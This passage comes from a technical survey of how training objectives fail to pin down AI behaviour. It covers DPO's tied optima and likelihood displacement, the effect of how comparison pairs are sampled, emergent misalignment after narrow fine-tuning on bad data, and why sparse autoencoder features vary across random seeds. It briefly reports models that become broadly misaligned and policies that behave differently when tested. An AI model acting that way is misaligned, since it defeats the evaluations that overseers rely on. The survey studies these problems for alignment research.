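where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Since Z is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from another. If people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss for that comparison is therefore

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ),

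where σ is the logistic curve. The log-ratios take the place of the reward model's scores.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that the free constant for each prompt doesn't change the best policy, so here it is harmless.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.2 each, and all other responses a combined 0.6. People compare only A and B, and 80% prefer A. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the ratio π/π₀ is four times as large for A as for B.

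A policy that gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.1 meets this condition, with ratios of 2 and 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.04 and 0.01 also meets it, with ratios of 0.2 and 0.05. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it is the same for both policies, however often people compare A and B. But the second policy puts 95% of its probability on responses nobody rated.

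The second policy can still be the best one under the KL penalty, even though it is further from the reference model. If the unrated responses keep their relative proportions, its KL divergence is 0.34, against 0.12 for the first. The penalty is traded off against the reward, and the comparisons contain no evidence about the reward of unrated responses. The second policy is best, penalty included, if those responses all have a reward 2.07 higher than A's, and the first is best if their reward is 0.88 lower than A's.

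In the two-stage method, the reward model estimates scores for unrated responses. DPO has no such step, so how it treats those responses depends on the language model's own inductive bias and the course of training. Comparing pairs drawn from everything the reference model could write would eventually single out one solution, but real datasets usually contain only a few rated responses per prompt, out of an astronomical number of possible ones.

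*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) showed that the tied solutions can include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses outside the dataset. The result assumes that each response appears in only one comparison and that the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. With one label per pair, the data look as if people always prefer the winner, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows. In the limit, the rejected responses must have zero probability, but the preferred ones need only keep some, however little, so the rest can go to responses outside the dataset. A larger β slows the drift toward these solutions but doesn't rule them out.

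Real networks can't adjust each response separately, because all responses share the same weights. Fisch and colleagues reply that a model with billions of parameters and one or a few labels per example is closer to their assumption of separate adjustment than it first appears. Researchers have also often seen DPO lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, an effect called likelihood displacement.

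As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues proposed training an explicit reward model after all and fitting the policy's log-ratios to its scores. This worked about as well as DPO on ordinary preference data and better on biased data. It also brings back the question of which reward model to trust.

### The penalty, the reference model and the stopping point

Even between A and B, the comparisons alone don't determine the policy. If 80% of comparisons favor A, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by 4^(1/β). This factor is 4 at β = 1, 16 at β = 0.5 and about a million at β = 0.1.

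The reference model sets the starting odds. If it had given A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.1, the same comparisons at β = 1 would lead to odds of 12 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that wrote the compared responses as the reference when they have it. When they don't, they train a model to imitate the preferred responses and use that as the reference, so the starting odds already reflect some of the preference.

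The number of passes through the data matters too, because training rarely reaches the extreme odds that a small β allows. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Judged by GPT-4, the trained model beat the starting model 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three. Stopping after one pass therefore acted as a regularizer, although the loss has no term for it.

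### Restoring or changing the penalty

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, attribute the tie to a missing part of the regularizer. They prove that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as a sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often people prefer it. The second pulls the log-ratios of different responses towards each other. It needs no preference labels, so it could cover every response, but ordinary DPO computes it only for the rated pairs.

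With the full regularizer, any optimal policy has the same ratio π/π₀ for all unrated responses, a higher ratio for responses that tend to win, and a lower one for those that tend to lose. In the example, the policy that gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.1 meets this condition, with ratios of 2 for A, 0.83 for the unrated responses and 0.5 for B. The policy that gives them 0.04 and 0.01 has ratios of 0.2, 1.58 and 0.05, so the full regularizer excludes it because A's ratio is lower than that of the unrated responses. Computing the term for every response is impossible in practice, so Guo and colleagues treat all unrated responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the rated ones.

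This repair favours policies that treat every unrated response as average. That assumption is a sensible default, but it gives a dangerous response the same ratio as a harmless one if nobody rated either.

Other repairs change the form of the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak. They add a chi-squared penalty, which rises much faster when a response becomes far more likely than it was under the reference model. Their method, χPO, favours responses that the data cover well. They prove that it can compete with any policy whose responses are well covered, even if coverage elsewhere is poor.

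Pipano and colleagues focus on responses that lose probability. They prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the KL penalty covers all responses or only the rated ones. If it covers only the rated ones, and some unrated response has at least as high a reward as every rated one, the best policy cuts each rated response to 37% of its reference probability or less. This happens because the KL penalty uses the function t log t, where t is the ratio π/π₀, and this function is lowest at t = 1/e. Their method, SquaredPO, instead uses ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability hasn't changed.

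All three methods apply the same logistic loss to the difference between two scores, but each defines the score differently. The table shows policies that fit the 80% preference perfectly at β = 1.

| Method | Score of a response | B and unrated responses, if A has 0.4 | B and unrated responses, if A has 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log t | 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.010 and 0.95 |
| χPO | t + log t | 0.23 and 0.37 | 0.012 and 0.95 |
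| SquaredPO | (log t)/t | 0.11 and 0.49 | 0.036 and 0.92 |

Neither new score removes the tie. One preference rate gives one equation, but the probabilities of A and B are two unknowns, so some policies that fit the rate perfectly still put almost all their probability on unrated responses. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they proved their condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

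The change can still help during training. In the Reddit experiment, SquaredPO's win rate against the starting model stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% for all four passes, while χPO's fell from 51.2% to 48.3%. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in SquaredPO's first pass, only 4.2% kept losing it in every later pass. But none of the methods improved much on the starting model, and one pass of DPO did at least as well as the other methods.

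*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few words or word fragments whose probability drops sharply, and adds a regularizer that acts on unlikely words or fragments. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), earlier experiments found that removing pairs of very similar responses can reduce displacement more than adding a term for imitating the preferred response. But the removed pairs may still contain useful information.

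### Which pairs people compare

Someone also has to choose which responses people see. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice mainly for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO's optimal policy raises a response's probability according to its average win rate against the sampled responses.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself. If the three responses appear equally often, B has the highest average win rate, at 60% against 57% for A. If C makes up only 10% of the sample, and A and B 45% each, A leads with 55.5% against 49.5% for B. Each sampling scheme leads to exactly one best policy, but which policy is best depends on the scheme, and the choice of scheme may go unexamined.

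If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, sampling cannot change the order of the responses, but it can change how strongly the policy concentrates on the top ones. Developers often use the current model to generate the responses for the next round of comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that under some settings this loop oscillates or collapses onto very few responses.

Which responses are compared can also matter when the Bradley-Terry model is right but the policy is too inflexible. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the probability of the first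 and so lowers that of the second, the best response. If most are between the second and third, DPO raises the probability of the second. Unlimited data doesn't remove this dependence on sampling, because it comes from misspecification rather than a tie between equally good solutions.

### Rules that agree on every training case

The gap discussed so far is between rated and unrated responses to the same prompt. Training on either comparisons or examples of correct answers also leaves open what a model does on kinds of input it never saw.

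In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) train small networks to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, a task for which the possible rules are known. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network can get every training case right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each kind. On the omitted strings, a network that checks the nesting always answers "no", and one that only counts always answers "yes".

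Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks, varying the random seed and the order of the data. Most learned to count brackets, some learned to check the nesting, and on average the networks rejected 31% of the omitted strings. They then added more strings that are almost correctly nested but end with extra closing brackets. Both rules reject these strings, so the additions don't favor either rule, yet all 100 new networks learned to count. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average rejection rate to about 50%.

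Data can therefore influence which rule a network learns even when both rules fit the data equally well. Wang and Murfet chose which strings to add by estimating how the strings would change each solution's complexity. They intended the second set to make the counting rule harder, but it worked by making the nesting rule easier.

The omitted strings make a good test because the researchers knew where the two rules differ, but nobody has a list of the possible rules for a language model. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds that behavioural tests alone may not distinguish between policies if they act differently when tested than they do otherwise.

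### Counting policies and preferring simple ones

Some people argue that advanced AI is likely to be misaligned because so many policies would pass training. Suppose a policy answers yes or no to 1,000 questions, and training fixes its answers to 900 of them. About 10³⁰ policies give the right answers to those 900, and only one of them also answers the other 100 as intended. If training picked among these policies at random, it would almost never pick the intended one.

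However, training doesn't pick a function at random. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same simple function, while a complicated function needs more precise settings, so gradient descent is much more likely to find a simple one. Also, if the counting argument were right, networks would do no better than chance on new questions of any kind, because a typical one of the 10³⁰ functions gets half of the remaining questions wrong. In fact, networks often do far better.

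This reply refutes the simple count, but it doesn't show that training finds the intended policy. That depends on whether the intended policy is the simplest one that fits the training data. In the bracket task, only two rules matter, both are simple, and most networks learned the one that fails on the omitted strings.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the aligned solution may not be the simplest one. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that complies on most training inputs could be simpler. The paper measures simplicity by the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby weight settings work about as well. Unlike program length, this measure doesn't depend on a choice of programming language, though it does depend on the network's architecture and the data.

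For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simpler solution is approximately

(difference in complexity) · log n − (difference in loss) · n.

Suppose the simpler solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and its coefficient is lower by 10. The learner then favours it until n reaches about 9,100, and favours the better-fitting solution after that. But if the two solutions fit equally well, more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler one.

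The formula is only a guide, because gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one that fit better, as the formula suggests. Their claim that the intended policy is the more complex one is still a conjecture, because they don't measure the complexity of aligned and misaligned behaviour in a real language model.

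### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning on narrow bad data gives some evidence about which solutions language models learn easily. At least two policies fit a set of examples of risky financial advice. A narrow policy gives bad advice only about money, and a general one behaves badly on many subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, describes how models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data can become broadly misaligned, a result that surveyed experts had not expected.

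Soligo and colleagues later compared the two solutions on measures of efficiency and stability. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's group found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. This fits the view that training strongly favors some solutions over others, and here the favored solution does more harm than the data required.

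Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution by changing how the learning rate rises and falls during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, but found no run that fit the training data at least as well as another and behaved clearly better elsewhere. The largest difference of this kind was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more answers. The narrow solution may still exist, since they varied only the schedule.

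They also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both led to broad misbehaviour, though the downvoted answers led to more. Part of the effect may therefore come from a model losing earlier safety training whenever it learns something new, rather than from generalizing bad behaviour.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the explanation "remains contested". It also cites evidence that the measured amount of misbehaviour changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

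An obvious remedy is to mix good answers on other subjects into the fine-tuning data, because the general solution would then fit the data worse than the narrow one. Researchers disagree about whether this works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* tested two sizes of Qwen model and found that no single property of the added data explains the disagreement. Much of the disagreement comes from the standard test, where longer prompts substantially change the measured amount of misbehaviour.

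## Why do two sparse dictionaries of the same network find different features?

Behavioural tests often can't show which rule a network has learned, so some researchers look inside it instead. As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. Each number is hard to interpret because it can be large for several unrelated subjects. According to a popular hypothesis, the network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. Researchers train a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find those directions, which together form a dictionary. Changing only the random seed for this training changes many of the entries, which makes it hard to treat any one dictionary as an inventory of the network's concepts.

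### From activations to features

For an activation h, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation into a code z with one number for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets negative numbers to zero, and training pushes most of the others to zero too. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number in z. These directions are the columns of W_dec, and the two b terms are learned constants.

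The original version minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ |zᵢ|,

the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of absolute values in the code. The penalty favours codes with few active features, but it also shrinks the features that stay active. If a single feature should have the value x, minimizing (x − z)² + αz gives z = x − α/2, so the value always comes out too small. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the k largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero. That avoids the shrinkage but allows the same number of features for every word, however simple or complicated its context.

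Reordering the features changes nothing that matters. Rescaling them can lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by doubling a direction's length and halving its coefficient, so engineers usually fix the length of every direction at 1.

### Six directions on a circle

Suppose the activations are pairs of numbers spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder has six features, only one of which may be active at a time. The best arrangement spaces the six directions 60° apart. An activation at an angle θ from the nearest direction gets the value cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. Since θ is spread evenly between −30° and 30°, the mean squared error is

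½ − sin(60°) / (2π/3) ≈ 0.087.

Rotating all six directions by the same angle leaves this error exactly unchanged, so more activations from the circle would not break the tie between the original and rotated dictionaries.

The choice still matters to someone who labels the features. If the circle represents the time of day, one dictionary might have features centred on midnight, 4 am, 8 am, noon, 4 pm and 8 pm. Another, turned by 30°, would have them at 2 am, 6 am, 10 am and so on, with noon on the border between two features. A researcher who trained only the first might report that the network has a concept of noon, although nothing distinguishes that point on the circle. Real networks contain such loops. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found one for the days of the week in GPT-2.

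### "Blue square", or "blue" and "square"?

In other cases, the sparsity rule determines which features the dictionary learns. A dictionary can reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly by adding the axis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with the value 1, or by using the single diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with the value √2. The L1 penalty is 2 for the axis directions and 1.41 for the diagonal, so minimizing it favors the diagonal. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 allows either one equally, but with k = 1, only the diagonal gives an exact reconstruction.

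Leask and colleagues describe the same choice for a network that represents three colours and three shapes. One dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". Another could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time, such as "blue square". The second dictionary is sparser, so a sparsity penalty favours it whenever there is room for nine features, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Here the objective has one optimum, so every run could find "blue square" without anyone having examined whether the objective is the right one.

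### Spark and coherence

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them adds up to zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different exact codes with at most k active features each, because subtracting one code from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. The two axis directions and the diagonal have a spark of 3, since any three directions in a plane are dependent. This guarantees unique codes for k = 1 but not for k = 2, which is why (1, 1) has two codes.

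The spark of a large dictionary is impractical to compute, so researchers often use its coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ, so codes are unique if μ(2k − 1) < 1. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, but the dictionary in the plane is a counterexample. It meets this condition with μ = 0.71 and k = 2, but (1, 1) has two codes.

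Both conditions concern the codes for a dictionary that is already known. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the dictionary can also be unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The data must be exact sums of at most k directions from a dictionary with a spark above 2k, and there must be enough of it. One of their theorems uses k + 1 random examples for every possible set of k features. That is 2,240 examples for 16 features with 3 active at a time, and about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 features with 40 active. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so training on less data may still succeed.

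*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to TopK autoencoders. It shows that the guarantee holds if the autoencoder reconstructs suitable data perfectly and its encoder recovers every sparse code from the activation that the code produces. In a simulation with 16 true features, 3 active at a time, TopK dictionaries matched the true directions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for L1 dictionaries.

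Autoencoders trained on real networks don't reconstruct perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) identifies two further obstacles. Codes can't be negative, so trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, which push the coherence close to 1. The encoder, a single linear step followed by a cutoff, may also be too simple to find the best code for a given dictionary.

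The dictionaries in their experiments are too large to meet the coherence condition. With 4,096 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, but k = 40 requires a coherence below 0.013. The spark condition is much easier to meet, since randomly chosen directions in that space have a spark of 769. But a high spark rules out only exact ties, and many different codes can still give approximate reconstructions that are about equally close.

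Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. On Pythia 160M, a small open language model, the matched directions of two TopK dictionaries had a mean cosine of 0.81. But on the same input, the intersection of their active feature sets was only 40% as large as the union, so they shared roughly 23 of the 40 features each activated. Two researchers could largely agree on the dictionary and still disagree about which features a sentence activates.

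### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Because features have no natural order, they paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, using an algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder's detectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

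By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted well where it would be active. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction. So a clear description of a feature is weak evidence that another run would find it.

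In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often individual features reappear. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

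Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to make the comparison fair given that unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often concerned phrases or groups of related meanings.

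This is reassuring for describing what a network does with typical text, but less so for safety research, where the feature of interest may concern something the network rarely does. Such a feature contributes little to average reconstruction, and rare features are also the least reproducible. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, the mean cosine similarity between matched features was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

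### The same space, divided differently

An unstable feature can still reflect real structure in the data. In the circle example, the six directions change from run to run but always lie in the same plane, which is a property of the data. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the space that best covers the unstable features of one run also accurately describes those of other runs.

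That space has an effective dimension 59% to 65% that of the full activation space, compared with about 80% for stable features. Two spaces that large overlap substantially by chance, so the finding is weaker than the picture of a single plane suggests.

A simulation shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features. The true dictionary had 80 features in general directions and 20 that lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds almost always recovered the 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

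### Why the percentages disagree

The published figures range from under 2% to about 80%, partly because they measure different things. The lowest comes from *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), which applied two rules to the same TopK dictionaries.

| Source | Network and dictionary size | Rule or measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder both match | 30% |
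| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Encoder and decoder both match | 42% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M, 16,384 | Encoder and decoder both match | Under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M, 16,384 | Decoder matches | Under 10% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder matches | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 16,384 | Mean cosine of matched decoder directions | 0.80 |

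The last figure, 0.80, is a mean cosine, so it doesn't measure the share of features that match. Many near-perfect matches and a minority of very poor ones could produce the same mean. The average reappearance rate of 75% is the share of one dictionary's features that should have a match in another run, which makes it the same kind of number as the 42% for Pythia.

Several things could explain the gap between those two. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and theirs were at least twice the size of those for GPT-2. They also studied another model and took activations from a different part of the layer. Their rule is stricter because the encoder has to match as well, and the results for Pythia 70M suggest that this requirement can remove many matches. Requiring one-to-one partners matters much less, since the set of matched features hardly changed when Gerasimov and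 colleagues did so. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

The threshold of 0.7 is a convention, and it allows matched directions to differ by up to 46°. On the circle, no direction is more than 30° from its nearest counterpart in a turned dictionary, so all six features would count as shared, including the one for noon. In hundreds of dimensions the threshold is stricter, because unrelated directions are nearly always close to 90° apart. There is also evidence that similar directions tend to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of descriptions of matched features from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

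Researchers also disagree about which sparsity rule gives more consistent features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 dictionaries depended less on the seed than TopK ones, even with the same number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 more stable. With about 62 features active, 81% of the features in their L1 dictionary were stable, against 52% for TopK with 64 active, though the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%). Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia 160M, where TopK was among the most consistent of seven designs. Their L1 dictionaries contained many features that were hardly ever active, which lowered the average consistency and may explain part of the conflict.

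### A larger dictionary is not just a longer one

Even if the seed had no effect, someone would still have to choose the dictionary's size. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved it, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information. Features similar to existing ones usually made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already there, but they could replace the features they resembled.

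Some of the replacements resembled several smaller-dictionary features at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To test whether such features are compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one large dictionary. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time.

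The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts it found depend on its own size and sparsity rule, so they are no more definitive than the features they replace. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size yields a complete list of indivisible features, and suggest trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

A small example shows why dictionary size changes the features. Suppose the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common. Two features along the axes reconstruct all three exactly, with L1 penalties of 1, 1 and 2. Adding a unit-length diagonal feature can't improve the reconstruction, but it lowers the total penalty from 4 to 3.41, so training favors adding it.

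Having more dictionary entries than true features can also make the learned features less consistent between runs. Song and colleagues simulated data with 80 true features and trained dictionaries with 160 entries. Each dictionary contained good matches for the true features, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. With spare entries, several directions can represent the same true feature, and different runs may learn different ones.

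### Features in a network that has learned nothing

If a method finds convincing features in a network with random weights, those features can't be evidence of what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with randomized weights. A standard quality measure uses a language model to describe each feature, then checks how well the description predicts where the feature is active. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially the larger ones.

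The scores do measure something, because they fell to about chance when every word received fresh random numbers as its input. A random network still carries information about which word it is reading, and an autoencoder can recover that information. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every layer, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers, a difference the usual scores didn't capture.

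When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the features that were stable across seeds disappeared, although the descriptions could still score well. Agreement between seeds is therefore a useful check, but it can err in both directions. "Blue square" could reappear in every run because the sparsity rule prefers it, and the features on the circle change from run to run even though the circle is real.

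### What the remedies fix

One remedy is to add another regularizer. Jedryszek and Crook added a small L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights, to TopK autoencoders for Pythia 70M. Among features still in use, the share that matched across seeds under the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features were still in use, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

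The surviving features also seemed more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A judge model found the expected change in 13.0% of samples, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. The comparison excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description, and counting those as failures lowers the 13.0% to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a better dictionary size, but they didn't compare their dictionary with an ordinary one of that size. The penalty therefore mainly seems to determine how finely the dictionary divides the activations, and the gain in agreement isn't evidence that the network divides them that way.

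Wang and colleagues impose an order on the features instead. Their training objective measures how well the first feature alone reconstructs the activations, how well the first two do together, and so on. If the dictionary was already unique except for its order, this only fixes the order, which is a harmless convention. In other cases it can also change which features are found. For example, an ordinary linear autoencoder with few features finds the right subspace but not particular directions within it, and the ordering selects the directions along which the data vary most.

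In a simulation where some features were more common than others, the ordered dictionaries matched the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.81, against 0.48 for ordinary ones. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the order of features agreed well between runs and the earliest features were more stable. Over the whole dictionary, however, the directions were less stable than in two existing designs that order features only in groups. Wang and colleagues warn that a wrongly chosen order can suppress equally valid alternatives. Nobody knows whether a language model's concepts have an order, as the simulated features did.

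Pooling uses the differences between runs to identify the features that a training procedure finds reliably. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the pooled dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Like an ensemble of reward models, pooling can't remove a bias that all the runs share, so a "blue square" produced by the sparsity rule would survive. The further training also made some features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

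Nelson and colleagues try to satisfy the conditions for uniqueness directly. They allow negative numbers in the code, so one feature can replace a pair of opposites. They also add a penalty that pushes features likely to be active together towards right angles, and replace the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. They prove that, if the data are varied enough and the features satisfy a version of the right-angle condition, independent runs converge on the same dictionary and codes as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

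In the simplest simulation, the full method raised the overlap of active features between runs from 0.11 to almost 1. The results on Pythia 160M were mixed.

| Version, each adding to the one above | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Penalty towards right angles | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
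| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative values produced the most stable dictionaries. The full method had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less stable than the plain TopK version. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining difficulty lies in the optimization. In the simulations, a true dictionary existed and roughly met the conditions, so stability coincided with correctness. In a language model, concepts that the network uses together may not be at right angles, and the penalty would then favour a dictionary that fits it better over one that represents the network faithfully.

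None of these remedies would select a single dictionary for the circle. Reconstruction error, the L2 penalty, the ordering and the penalty towards right angles all stay the same when the six directions turn together, and pooling does not favour one angle over another. An L1 penalty on the weights favours directions along the axes, which would narrow the choice to two dictionaries. Six evenly spaced directions can include the horizontal axis or the vertical axis but not both, and the penalty is the same either way. If midnight is at the top of the circle, one of these dictionaries has a feature centred on noon and the other does not. Even this narrowing would come only from the choice of coordinates for the circle.

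### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because it tested so many locations that some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with the plausible explanations that interpretability methods produce for random networks. It argues that interpretability also has a deeper problem that better statistical tests won't solve, which is that for many common questions about a network, several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well.

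An explanation here means a simplified model that answers questions about the network. An explanation task has three parts: the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. In the circle example, the question is how to rebuild each activation, the allowed explanations are sets of six directions and the measure is squared error. Every rotation of a best set is equally good, so an honest answer would include all of them.

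Experiments that intervene on the network can also support several explanations equally well. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, and both are normally active. Removing one doesn't change the behaviour, because the other still produces it. If a researcher keeps only the first, the behaviour remains, so the first seems to explain it, but the same is true of the second. Removing both would show that the behaviour needs at least one of them. More experiments resolve the ambiguity here, whereas for dictionaries the paper mainly recommends restricting the allowed explanations, which is another regularizer that has to be justified.

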